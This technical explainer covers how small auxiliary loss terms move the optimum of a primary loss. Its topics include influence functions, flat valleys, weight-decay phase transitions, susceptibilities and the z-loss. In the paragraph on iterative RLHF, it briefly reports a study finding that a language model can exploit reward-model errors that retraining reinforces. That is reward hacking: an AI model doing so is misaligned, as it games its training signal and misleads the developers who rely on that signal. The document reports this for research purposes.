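Under the PŁ condition, the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum, so every stationary point is a global minimum. Strong convexity implies the condition, since setting θ′ = θ* in the definition and replacing the right-hand side with its lowest possible value gives the PŁ inequality with the same μ. The converse is false, and *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives a constant function as a counterexample because it satisfies the PŁ condition trivially. A less trivial example is θ² + 3sin²θ, whose curvature falls to −4 but whose only stationary point is its minimum at 0. *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (2026) compares ten conditions of this family and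 finds that in more than one dimension only strong convexity implies convexity.

At any stationary point of F, the primary gradient has length λ‖∇g(θ_λ)‖. Inserting this into the condition gives

f(θ_λ) − f(θ*) ≤ λ²‖∇g(θ_λ)‖²/(2μ).

Unlike the value bound, this bound holds at every stationary point of F, including poor local minima. If training stops before reaching a stationary point, when the gradient of F has length ε, the bound still holds with λ‖∇g(θ_λ)‖ replaced by λ‖∇g(θ_λ)‖ + ε. In the one-parameter example, the bound equals the excess loss at every λ.

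The bound contains the auxiliary gradient at θ_λ, which one can measure only after training. If f is strongly convex and g is convex, the auxiliary gradient at θ* can replace it. For x and y above, the resulting bound is 0.0001, twice the true excess of 0.00005.

The PŁ condition also limits distance, but only to the nearest minimiser. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) proves that the condition implies quadratic growth, meaning that f(θ) − f(θ*) is at least μ/2 times the squared distance from θ to the nearest minimiser. Some minimiser therefore lies within λ‖∇g(θ_λ)‖/μ of θ_λ. When f has many equally good minima, that minimiser may be far from the one that training on f alone would reach. *On Penalty-based Bilevel Gradient Descent Method* (2023) similarly argues, without assuming convexity, that a large penalty leaves the penalised objective with only a small gradient, and that an error bound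 then implies that a solution of that objective is nearby.

*Lectures on optimization* notes that the condition holds for certain models with more parameters than training examples, which is largely why it has attracted recent interest. For a large language model, it is still an assumption. The ratio ‖∇f‖²/(2[f − f(θ*)]) at any one setting of the parameters gives an upper limit on μ, but no sample of settings can establish a lower limit.

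### Losses flatter than a parabola

If f grows more slowly than a parabola near its minimum, the shift no longer shrinks in proportion to λ. For example, if f = θ⁴ and g = −θ, setting the slope of F to zero gives 4θ³ = λ, so the shift is (λ/4)^(1/3). The minimum moves by 0.063 at λ = 0.001 and by 0.0063 at λ = 0.000001, so cutting the weight by a factor of 1,000 reduces the shift only by a factor of ten. The first-order formula does not apply here because H is zero at θ*.

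The value bound leads to a general rule. Let d be the distance from θ to the nearest minimiser of f, and suppose that f(θ) − f(θ*) ≥ c·d^α for some c > 0 and α > 1. This condition is a Hölderian error bound, which *Penalty-based Methods for Simple Bilevel Optimization under Hölderian Error Bounds* (2024) uses to work out how large a penalty must be. If g changes by at most G per unit of distance, the value bound gives c·d^α ≤ λGd at θ_λ, and hence

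d ≤ (λG/c)^(1/(α−1)).

The shift is at most proportional to λ when α = 2, but it can grow like the cube root of λ when α = 4, as in the example. The excess loss is less affected because it is at most λGd. For f = θ⁴ it is (λ/4)^(4/3), which shrinks faster than λ as λ approaches 0.

In the extreme case, f has no minimiser. For example, a linear classifier whose training data can be separated perfectly can always lower an exponential loss by making its parameters larger. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for almost all such datasets, adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² gives a solution that grows like ln(1/λ) as λ shrinks. For the one-parameter loss e^(−θ), the penalised minimum is at 3.39 for λ = 10⁻², 7.23 for λ = 10⁻⁴ and 11.4 for λ = 10⁻⁶. The primary loss falls from 0.034 to 0.00001 over this range, and the parameter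 keeps growing without limit as λ approaches zero.

### Influence functions

Influence functions apply the first-order formula to a single training example. Let f be the average loss over n examples, and let g be the loss ℓ on one of them. Adding λℓ to f gives this example extra weight and moves the minimum by about −λH⁻¹∇ℓ(θ*). Removing the example corresponds to λ = −1/n, so the minimum moves by about H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ*)/n. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of a quantity such as the loss on a test question predicts how retraining without the example would change that quantity. The method comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017.

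*On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) studies the same kind of perturbation in preference learning, where people compare two answers and a model is trained to score the preferred one higher. The paper adds one comparison with an infinitesimal weight at a strict minimum with positive curvature in every direction. Let s be the score of the preferred answer minus that of the other. The new loss falls as s rises, so the first-order formula moves the parameters along H⁻¹∇s. This changes s in proportion to ∇sᵀH⁻¹∇s, which cannot be negative, so s never falls. The preferred answer's own score can still fall if the other answer's score falls at least as much. In experiments with six Llama models, the paper also reports single training steps that lowered the preferred answer's score.

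*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) applies influence functions to reward models, which learn from human judgements to score a language model's answers. When developers retrain the reward model on the language model's latest answers, each answer shifts the reward model's parameters by an amount called its influence. Standard training ignores this effect, and the paper shows that the language model can then exploit errors in the reward model that retraining reinforces. The paper's correction includes the influence term. Its derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, and the version run on a one-billion-parameter Llama model omits the inverse Hessian because of the computation it requires.

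### How well influence functions predict retraining

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum with positive curvature in every direction. Linear models can satisfy this assumption, and *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (2025) reports that influence functions agree well with retraining for them. Neural networks usually don't satisfy it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Hessian often has zero or negative eigenvalues, that developers rarely train to convergence, and that retraining with a different random seed can change the result.

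*Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the usual remedy for a bad Hessian is to replace it with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues for standard losses, plus a damping term δI. Along a direction of curvature h, damping replaces 1/h with 1/(h + δ). This multiplies the predicted shift by h/(h + δ), the same factor that weight decay applies to a coordinate, so the prediction nearly leaves out the flattest directions.

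According to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), the modified formula instead approximates the effect of reweighting an example while also penalising any departure from the current parameters and predictions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted this interpretation for language models. The substitution can also reduce accuracy. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) studies a closely related first-order estimate of how predictions respond to changes in the training targets. On images of handwritten digits, switching from the exact Hessian to a Gauss–Newton matrix lowered the estimate's R², the share of variance explained, from 0.92 to 0.74.

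To see what unfinished training does, suppose gradient descent with step size η runs on f + λg. Let r be the derivative of the current parameters with respect to λ, at λ = 0. Each step changes it to

r − η(Hr + ∇g),

where H and ∇g are evaluated at the current parameters. This stops changing when Hr = −∇g, which is the first-order formula. How long that takes depends on the curvature. In the example with x and y, starting from θ* with η = 0.01, the steep coordinate reaches its new position in one step. The flat one has covered less than 10% of its distance after 1,000 steps and needs about 30,000 to cover 95%. In a direction with no curvature, r grows for as long as g pushes that way.

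Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, analyse the corresponding calculation for stochastic gradient descent, where each run ends at a different setting. They treat the trained parameters as a sample from a distribution and study how removing an example changes that distribution. Their main theorem does not require convexity, but it assumes that the step size decays suitably, that the example's gradient has no component along directions of zero curvature at a minimum, and that the nonzero curvatures are not arbitrarily small. Under these assumptions, in runs that converge to a local minimum, r converges to the influence function plus a component along those directions that depends on the run's history. They expect r to diverge in runs that end at a saddle point.

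On a small regression task, predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between predictions from influence functions and from differentiating through the whole training run reached about 90% late in training. The correlation was higher for smaller steps. The component that influence functions miss had almost no effect on the quantities measured. This result compares two methods of prediction and doesn't test either against retraining. In a separate test on the same data, Mlodozeniec and colleagues retrained networks without a chosen subset of examples. The distribution predicted by differentiating through the run was closer to the retrained distribution than the original distribution was.

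They also argue that removing a single example is "not broken, just noisy" as a test. The change is so small compared with the variation between runs that detecting it requires many retrained models. An auxiliary loss averaged over the whole dataset with a weight of 0.01 counts for far more than one example among millions, which has weight 1/n. The shift it causes should therefore be easier to distinguish from the noise, but a first-order formula is less likely to predict it accurately.

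Fixing the initial parameters and the order of the data removes the noise. *MAGIC* (2025) then computes the exact derivative of the final model's output by working backwards through the training run, and predicts the effect of changing the data almost exactly. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that this is still a first-order prediction, so its success suggests that, for these changes to the data, the main weakness of classical influence functions is that they assume a converged minimum, not that they use a linear approximation. But the training procedure must be smooth, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) finds that the validity of the predictions depends on the training recipe.

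Another approach uses local curvature without inverting H. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and Adam, 2025) samples many parameter settings near the trained model and measures the covariance between the losses on two examples. If the loss is nearly quadratic, the samples spread most along flat directions, so this covariance carries the same information as the inverse Hessian. The covariance remains well defined when H has no inverse. The paper reports state-of-the-art results in predicting the outcomes of retraining experiments.

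The evidence for large language models is mixed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that simple word matching beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a controlled test with GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed all the sentences they could find that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, retrained, and kept the test questions that only the original model got right. They then checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highest for those questions. In the largest model, the removed sentences accounted for up to 86% of the top ten for sentences like "There are few cars",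 but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were indirectly relevant, such as those mentioning only one of the two entities in a fact.

Of the three methods tested, the one that ignored curvature by using the identity matrix for H was consistently the weakest. K-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer, was the most consistent. Curvature therefore helps to identify which data matter, even in networks that violate the formula's assumptions. The test does not show whether the predicted shifts are the right size, because Sindlinger and colleagues rescale every gradient to the same length before comparing them.

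## Flat valleys and several minima, where small weights can cause large moves

The curvature bound divides by μ, the smallest curvature of the primary loss, so it gives no limit on the parameter shift when μ is zero. In large networks μ is usually zero, and a network with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output equals the input. A natural loss is f = (ab − 1)². Every pair with ab = 1 minimises this loss, so the minima form curves instead of isolated points. At any minimum, the curvature is 2(a² + b²) across the curve and zero along it.

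Larger networks have many more flat directions. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) studies networks whose layers only multiply by matrices. If such a network has one hidden layer of width d and has learned r independent directions in the data, the Hessian has r(d − r) + r(r − 1)/2 zero eigenvalues. For d = 1,000 and r = 10, that is 9,945. The flat directions correspond to rotations of the hidden layer, and weight decay leaves them flat because these rotations change neither the output nor the sum of squared weights.

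In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) computed the fifty largest Hessian eigenvalues of a handwritten-digit classifier with about 118,000 parameters. All but the nine largest stayed close to zero. They also trained several copies to different minima, then added a penalty on the squared distance from one copy to another. A penalty weight of about 10⁻⁶ was enough to move the network along a path between the minima. The loss along the path fluctuated by about a hundredth of its maximum of 2.3. That is small compared with the loss from random guessing, but not necessarily compared with the loss of a well-trained classifier.

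### The minimiser that a small weight selects

When f has many minimisers, a small auxiliary term mainly determines which of them the combined optimum lies near. Suppose f is convex, and g is strictly convex (its value midway between two settings is always below the average of its values there) and grows without limit in every direction. Then exactly one minimiser of f, θ°, has the lowest value of g, and θ_λ tends to θ° as λ goes to zero.

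The proof compares the mixed loss at the two settings:

f(θ_λ) + λg(θ_λ) ≤ f(θ°) + λg(θ°).

Since f(θ_λ) cannot be below f(θ°), g(θ_λ) is at most g(θ°) for every λ, which keeps θ_λ in a bounded region. By the value bound, f(θ_λ) tends to the minimum of f as λ goes to zero, so any limit of θ_λ is a minimiser of f whose g is no higher than that of θ°. The only such minimiser is θ°, so θ_λ converges to it. The excess primary loss shrinks faster than λ, because g(θ°) − g(θ_λ) also goes to zero.

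If g is the squared length of the parameter vector, this is Tikhonov regularisation, a classical method for problems with many solutions. It selects the shortest minimiser. *A Proximal Newton Framework with Local Superlinear Convergence for Simple Bilevel Optimization* (2026) describes penalty methods with other choices of g as a generalisation of Tikhonov regularisation.

The parameter shift can stay large because training on f alone may end at a different minimiser from the one g favours. Take f = (x + y − 2)² and g = x² + y². The minimisers of f form a straight valley along the line x + y = 2, and the one with the lowest g is (1, 1). Gradient descent on f alone from (4, 0) moves straight across the valley and stops at (3, −1). The mixed loss f + λg has its minimum at x = y = 2/(2 + λ). The last column of the table shows how many steps of size 0.1 gradient descent on the mixed loss needs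 to cover 95% of the distance along the valley.

| λ | Excess primary loss | Distance from (3, −1) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 2.83 | 150 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 2.83 | 15,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0000000001 | 2.83 | 1.5 million |

A run that starts at the origin would reach (1, 1) without any auxiliary term, so the parameter shift depends on the starting point as well as on the two losses.

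The curvature of g can replace the missing curvature of f in a bound on the distance to θ°. Samadi, Burbano and Yousefian (2025), in *On iteratively regularized first-order methods for simple bilevel optimization*, prove an inequality for a strongly convex g with constant m. Because g(θ_λ) ≤ g(θ°), it implies

‖θ_λ − θ°‖² ≤ (2/m) ‖∇g(θ°)‖ d,

where d is the distance from θ_λ to the nearest minimiser of f. If f rises at least quadratically away from its minimisers, d is at most proportional to λ, so the distance to θ° is at most proportional to √λ.

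When a loss has several small auxiliary terms, the relative sizes of their weights matter even as all the weights shrink to zero. In *Principled MAP estimation for inverse problems*, Lagier, Tosel and colleagues (2026) restore damaged images by minimising a convex loss, after smoothing part of it by an amount σ² and adding a penalty on the squared distance to a reference image. As both perturbations vanish, the minimiser tends to the solution closest to the reference, provided the penalty's weight shrinks more slowly than σ². Otherwise, the smoothing could influence which solution the method selects.

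Without convexity, the same comparison shows that any limit of the global minimisers θ_λ has the lowest g among the minimisers of f, but several settings may share that value. For f = (ab − 1)² and g = a² + b², the mixed loss has two global minima when λ is below 1, at a = b = ±√(1 − λ), both with an excess loss of λ². Training without the penalty could end at (4, 0.25), which is 3.1 away from (1, 1).

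### How long the selection takes

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that gradient descent with tiny steps and small weight decay λ has two phases. The parameters first follow almost the same path as without weight decay and approach a valley of minima. After a time of order 1/λ, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, they begin to drift along the valley towards settings with a smaller norm.

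The order of the limits therefore matters. If λ goes to zero while the training time stays fixed, the result tends to the model trained without weight decay. If each run continues until it converges and λ then goes to zero, the result is a low-norm model, which may be far from that one. Whether a small weight matters in a finite run depends on λ multiplied by the training time.

The drift can greatly change behaviour on new inputs while the training loss hardly changes. Boursier and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 from half of its entries, with λ = 0.001. By time 1, the training loss was close to zero, but the model predicted the hidden entries poorly. Between times of about 100 and 10,000, all but three singular values of the reconstruction decayed towards zero, and the model recovered the original matrix. This delayed improvement on new data is called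 grokking. A small network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, behaved similarly on ten data points, although the theorem does not cover it.

The theorem assumes that the nonzero curvatures along the valley stay above some positive constant, and it excludes classifiers that can separate their training data perfectly, since their parameters grow without limit. It guarantees only that the drift approaches settings where the norm is stationary along the valley. These settings may not have the lowest norm overall, so the final model can still depend on where the first phase ended.

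Developers can also lower the weight during training. Samadi and colleagues prove that, for convex f and strongly convex g, a weighted average of the parameters converges to θ° if the weight falls roughly like 1/k at step k. In the straight valley, this rate matters because the distance travelled depends on the sum of the weights over all steps. The sum of 1/k grows without limit, but the sum of 1/k² does not, so training would stop short of θ° if the weight fell like 1/k². *Accelerated Inertial Gradient Algorithms with Vanishing Tikhonov Regularization* (2026) proves a similar selection result for a faster method that uses momentum.

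### Two wells

A small weight can also move the global minimum between separate valleys. Let

f(θ) = (θ² − 1)² + 0.1(1 − θ) and g(θ) = θ.

The primary loss has two wells, near θ = 1 and θ = −1. The right-hand well is deeper by about 0.2, and its minimum is at θ* = 1.012. The auxiliary loss pushes θ to the left. At λ = 0.1 it exactly cancels the tilt of the primary loss, so the two minima of F, at +1 and −1, have the same mixed loss. Just above that weight, the global minimum of F is close to −1. The parameter has then shifted by about 2, and the excess primary loss is 0.2006, just below the value bound of 0.2012.

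The bound is nearly tight because the two minima have equal mixed losses at the jump, so the rise in f equals λ times the fall in g. The first-order formula, which uses only the curvature at θ*, predicts a shift of 0.012. This is correct for the minimum in the right-hand well, which moves from 1.012 to 1, but that minimum is no longer the lowest.

The jump can occur at an arbitrarily small weight. If the tilt is t(1 − θ) instead of 0.1(1 − θ), the jump comes at λ = t, and the excess loss just after it is about 2t. With t = 0.0001, a weight of 0.0001 moves the parameter just as far, with an excess loss of only about 0.0002.

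If gradient descent starts at +1 and takes small steps, it stays in the right-hand well as long as that well has a minimum, so it does not make this jump at λ = 0.1. The minimum disappears at λ = 0.1 + 8/(3√3), or about 1.64, above which the slope of F, 4θ³ − 4θ + λ − 0.1, has no positive root.

| λ | Global minimum of F | Its excess loss | End of a run from +1 | Its excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
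| 0.09 | 1.001 | 0.0005 | 1.001 | 0.0005 |
| 0.11 | −1.001 | 0.201 | 0.999 | 0.0007 |
| 1 | −1.098 | 0.252 | 0.859 | 0.083 |
| 1.6 | −1.151 | 0.322 | 0.651 | 0.367 |
| 1.65 | −1.156 | 0.329 | −1.156 | 0.329 |

Between the last two rows, the weight rises and the run's primary loss falls. This can happen when a run escapes a poor local minimum, but the primary loss at a global minimiser never falls as the weight rises.

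Returning the weight to zero after the jump does not reverse the move. Gradient descent settles at −0.987, where the excess loss is 0.2. The endpoint of a run therefore depends on its history as well as on the current weight. Real training does not necessarily get stuck in this way, and in at least one fine-tuning experiment, removing a penalty undid its effect.

A non-convex auxiliary loss can cause a jump even when the primary loss has only one minimum, because it can create a second minimum in the combined loss. John, Vettam and Wu (2022), in *A novel nonconvex, smooth-at-origin penalty for statistical learning*, combine f = (θ − 3)², up to a constant, with g = 1 − exp(−10θ²). This penalty is nearly flat except close to zero. As λ grows, a second local minimum appears near zero and eventually becomes the global minimum. Comparing the combined loss at the two minima puts the jump at about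 λ = 8.9, where the excess primary loss rises from almost nothing to 8.8.

### Abrupt transitions as weight decay grows

Weight decay can cause similar jumps in networks, depending on their depth. With one hidden unit and the penalty a² + b², both weights of the small network shrink smoothly as λ rises and reach zero at λ = 1. A third weight changes the objectives to f = (abc − 1)² and g = a² + b² + c². At λ = 0.397, the product abc at the global minimum then drops from 0.5 to 0, and the primary loss jumps from 0.25 to 1. The nonzero local minimum exists until λ = 0.472. Setting all three weights to zero gives a local minimum at every positive λ. At λ = 0.01, for instance, three equal weights shrink to zero if they start below about 0.01 and grow if they start above it.

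In *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Ziyin and Ueda (2022) prove this pattern for linear networks of any width with a single output. With no hidden layer, the minimum changes smoothly at every positive λ. With one hidden layer, the network stops using its input when λ reaches the length of the vector of correlations between the inputs and the target, and the network's weights approach zero continuously. With two or more hidden layers, the weights jump to zero. In their experiments, the transition came at a λ of about 0.45 with one hidden layer, close to the predicted value, and at about 0.15 with two.

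This happens because, when all the weights in a network with D hidden layers are small, the benefit of learning is proportional to their size raised to the power D + 1, while the penalty is proportional to the square of their size. For D of 2 or more, the penalty therefore dominates close to zero, however small λ is. Ziyin and Ueda suggest penalising the norm raised to the power D + 2 instead. In their experiments, this removed the phase in which the network learns nothing, though the weights could still stay near zero for a long time during training.

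They also prove that the lowest value of the mixed loss never jumps in a network of finite depth, linear or not. Only the split between the primary loss and the penalty jumps. When measured training losses also jump, the runs have probably become trapped in local minima. With two hidden layers, runs that started from weights of about 0.3 tended to find the useful solution, while those that started from about 0.01 tended to find the trivial one. Over a wide range of λ, one of the two starting scales led to the wrong minimum.

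A network that learns several features can lose them one at a time. Ladewig and colleagues extend the theory to many outputs, where each feature is a direction in which the inputs predict the targets with some strength η. For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, their formulas give these thresholds:

| Strength η | One hidden layer: λ at which the feature vanishes | Two hidden layers: λ at which the global minimum loses it | Two hidden layers: λ at which the local minimum disappears |
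|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The weakest features disappear first. With two hidden layers, each feature drops straight from half its unpenalised strength to zero. In deeper networks, the threshold shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of layers. For η = 1, it is 0.10 with ten weight matrices and 0.010 with a hundred. A fixed penalty weight that is harmless in a shallow linear network can therefore remove every feature in a deep one.

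These formulas assume unlimited data and an input covariance that aligns with the features. With finite data, each training set has its own thresholds, so averaging over many sets blurs the transition. Gradient noise can let a run escape a local minimum, but Ladewig and colleagues expect this to be rare.

Nonlinear networks show similar transitions. Ziyin and Ueda studied networks with tanh units, which are nearly linear close to zero, and found a smooth transition with one hidden layer and a jump with two. They caution that their theory may not apply to ReLU networks. Ersoy and colleagues raised the weight decay in a digit classifier with two hidden layers and found five pronounced jumps in the primary loss. At each jump, the classifier lost the ability to recognise particular digits. Three models that started from different minima followed indistinguishable curves, and a tenfold higher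 learning rate did not move the transitions.

Ladewig and colleagues examined the singular values of that classifier's weight matrices and found that the effective rank, a measure of how many directions a matrix uses, dropped distinctly at the transitions. Below λ ≈ 0.02, however, the layers no longer had similar ranks and the singular values no longer changed suddenly. The linear theory therefore fails at the smallest values of λ, where the network is most nonlinear. All these networks are small, so the results do not show that language models have such transitions at the loss weights developers use.

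### Susceptibilities

When minima form valleys, the response of a single minimum to an auxiliary term may be infinite or undefined. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models of this kind, instead considers a whole region of good solutions. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced susceptibilities for neural networks on this basis. The method gives each parameter setting a probability proportional to

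exp(−N[f(θ) + λg(θ)]) · exp(−(γ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²),

where θ₀ is the trained model. A large N concentrates the distribution on settings with a low loss, and γ keeps it near θ₀. The auxiliary loss g is usually the change in average loss that results from a small change in the mix of training data.

For any measurable quantity φ, such as the loss on some dataset, the susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ changes with λ. Differentiating the average at λ = 0 gives

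d⟨φ⟩/dλ = −N · Cov(φ, g),

up to a normalising constant that varies between papers. The covariance is taken over the original distribution, so, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains in an application to reward models, one can predict the response without training on the changed data. Researchers estimate it by the same kind of sampling that Bayesian influence functions use.

If f is nearly quadratic and φ and g are nearly linear in this region, the derivative equals −∇φᵀ(H + (γ/N)I)⁻¹∇g. This is the first-order formula with damping γ/N, so the response in flat directions depends on the researcher's choice of γ and N.

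Susceptibilities can also become very large near a transition. In the double-well example at λ = 0.1, without the factor that keeps θ near θ₀, both wells are equally likely and the variance of θ is about 1. The average of θ changes with λ at a rate of about −N. With N = 1,000, it falls from 0.96 to −0.96 as λ goes from 0.098 to 0.102. If γ is large enough to confine the distribution to the right-hand well, the rate is only about −1/8 and does not reveal the other well.

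*Patterning* (2026) tested whether susceptibilities can guide real training. It collected the susceptibilities of a small language model into a matrix and found the matrix's principal components, the patterns that account for most of its variation. Reweighting the training data along the second component from the start of training sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit, the mechanism that lets such a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. On a synthetic task of checking whether parentheses balance, a related intervention determined which of two algorithms the network learned.

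The reasoning in *Patterning* assumes that gradient descent finds the solutions that the probability distribution favours. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that a susceptibility describes an average over settings around the current parameters, whereas the network's response depends on how training continues. Susceptibilities also do not show how much that response would vary from one continuation to another.

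## Auxiliary terms that leave the primary optimum in place

Some auxiliary terms do not move the primary optimum, either at every weight or at weights up to a known threshold. Each guarantee depends on a condition that may not hold in real training.

### A shared minimiser

If θ* minimises both f and g, it also minimises the mixed loss f + λg at every weight. Any other minimiser θ_λ of the mixed loss also has zero excess primary loss, by the value bound, because g(θ*) − g(θ_λ) cannot be positive.

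Milanesio and colleagues construct such a case. A teacher network with one hidden layer produces a main output and an auxiliary output for each input. A student network with the same number of hidden units is trained on the teacher's outputs plus random noise. The student's two outputs share its hidden layer but have separate output weights, which the analysis fixes at the teacher's values. A student whose hidden layer matches the teacher's minimises both losses, so adding the auxiliary loss does not move the minimum.

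The student still makes errors, because each training step follows a single noisy example and the parameters keep fluctuating around the teacher's. For a linear network with a small learning rate, the error on the main task, relative to training without the auxiliary loss, is

1 − ρ²λ(1 − λ)/(1 + λ).

Here λ is the auxiliary weight, which the paper calls β, and ρ is the correlation between the two lists of output weights. The two tasks are the same when ρ = 1 and unrelated when ρ = 0. The formula assumes that the two lists have the same length and the two sets of labels are equally noisy.

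| λ | Relative error, ρ = 1 | Relative error, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.918 | 0.980 |
| 0.41 | 0.828 | 0.957 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.667 | 1.167 |

The best weight is λ = √2 − 1, or about 0.41, for any nonzero ρ, and it lowers the error by at most about 17%. At λ = 2, the error can be two-thirds higher, even though the minimum has not moved.

The case ρ = 1 shows where these numbers come from. The student then receives two noisy labels for the same target, and combining them multiplies the noise variance by (1 + λ²)/(1 + λ)². But the second loss also multiplies the effective learning rate by 1 + λ, which increases the fluctuations. At λ = 1 the noise variance halves and the learning rate doubles, so the effects cancel. A developer could also reduce the fluctuations by lowering the learning rate, but training would be slower.

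The limit of 17% applies only when the labels are equally noisy. If the noise in the auxiliary labels has half the standard deviation of the noise in the main labels, the best weight rises to 1.24 and the error can fall by 38%. If it has twice the standard deviation, the best weight is 0.12 and the error falls by at most 6%.

The auxiliary loss can also help the student reach the minimum. Milanesio and colleagues simulated 900 combinations of teacher and starting point for a nonlinear network. The student reached the expected error in 825 of them with λ = 0.41, compared with 457 without the auxiliary loss. Only six succeeded without it and failed with it.

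The losses share a minimiser only if the student has enough capacity for both tasks. Milanesio and colleagues leave students of other sizes to future work, but a small example illustrates the problem. The inputs are two independent numbers, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The main target is x₁ and the auxiliary target is (x₁ + x₂)/√2. A linear network needs two hidden units to learn both targets exactly. With one, it can learn either target alone, but the minimum of the mixed loss fits neither exactly. The excess mean squared error on the main target is then 0.0025 at λ = 0.1, 0.038 at λ = 0.41 and 0.146 at λ = 1.

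If the auxiliary target is x₂ instead, the single hidden unit represents x₁ whenever the auxiliary weight λ is below 1, so the auxiliary loss does not affect performance on the main task. When λ is above 1, the unit represents x₂ and the network cannot perform the main task at all.

The condition also fails for a fixed training set with noisy labels, because the noise generally gives the two losses slightly different minimisers. Milanesio and colleagues avoid this by drawing a new example at every step.

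### The z-loss and a direction that the primary loss ignores

An auxiliary term can also leave the primary optimum in place if it acts only in a direction along which f is constant. The z-loss, common in language-model training, nearly meets this condition.

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits z_i into probabilities by dividing each exp(z_i) by their sum, Z. If the correct token is y, the cross-entropy loss is

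−log p_y = log Z − z_y.

Adding the same number a to every logit raises both terms of the loss by a, so their difference, the loss, doesn't change. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) describes the same property in terms of curvature, with the Hessian with respect to the logits having a zero eigenvalue in the direction that raises them all equally.

The z-loss is (log Z)², averaged over tokens, where Z is the softmax normaliser. Adding a constant a to every logit for a token changes its term to (log Z + a)² without changing any probability, so setting a = −log Z makes the term zero. If the network can produce this shift for every input, some minimiser of the cross-entropy also has zero z-loss. Adding the z-loss then only narrows the set of cross-entropy minimisers, and the excess primary loss is zero for every z-loss weight.

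Large logits can destabilise training because computers make larger rounding errors on larger numbers. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) repeat an example with one logit of 128.5 and ten of 128. The first token should have probability 0.142, but rounding its logit to 128 lowers this to 0.091. For their largest model, with 221 million parameters, the final loss was on average 0.41 above its best value across seven learning rates. A z-loss of weight 0.0001 reduced this gap to 0.11, although some runs still diverged at high learning rates.

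The z-loss can leave the optimum in place, but a gradient step on it usually changes some logits more than others, and only an equal change to every logit is guaranteed to leave cross-entropy the same. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (Kim, 2026) shows that the gradient of the z-loss with respect to the logits is proportional to the vector of probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and log Z is positive, a gradient step lowers the first logit nine times as much as the second. The prediction becomes less confident until the cross-entropy gradient restores it.

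There are also several ways in which the optimum itself can move:

- **Limited capacity.** Each logit is usually the dot product of the network's last hidden state and a vector for that token. To shift all the logits by the right amount, the network must encode log Z in its hidden state. A small network may have to give up some accuracy to do this.
- **Centred logits.** Some models subtract the average token vector, so the logits always average zero and no common shift is possible. Over a vocabulary of V tokens, log Z is then at least log V, and it equals log V only if every token has the same probability. A z-loss on these logits penalises confidence.
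- **Soft-capping.** Some models pass each logit through a function such as 30·tanh(z/30) to limit its size. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) points out that a common shift before this step is no longer a common shift after it. For example, logits of 1 and 0 are still about 1 apart after capping, but logits of 31 and 30 are only 0.41 apart.

When the logits are centred, the first-order formula gives the size of the shift. For example, with two tokens whose correct probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, a penalty of (log Z − log 2)² with weight 10⁻⁴ raises the cross-entropy about 10⁻⁸ above its minimum.

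Kim's measurements are consistent with a z-loss worsening perplexity very slightly. After 4,800 steps of further training on Wikipedia text, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 21.05 without a z-loss, 21.07 with the usual z-loss at weight 0.0001, and 21.04 with a z-loss on centred logits. The standard deviations over three runs were about 0.01. In a separate experiment at weight 0.001, the corresponding perplexities were 21.90, 21.91 and 21.84. Centring the logits without a z-loss gave 22.05, although centring does not change the cross-entropy in exact arithmetic. Differences of this size therefore do not show that the optimum has moved.

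An auxiliary term that leaves the optimum in place can still disturb training on the way there, as the larger weight did. The 99th percentile of the gradient norm was 48 with the usual z-loss and 5.6 without it, so most steps were small but a few were very large.

The training path also depends on the software. The language model OLMo 2 was trained with a z-loss weight of 0.0001. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes two implementations that computed the same z-loss but different gradients, probably because of rounding. The difference did not affect the cross-entropy or the model's performance on other tasks, but as a precaution the developers retrained from the point where the runs diverged.

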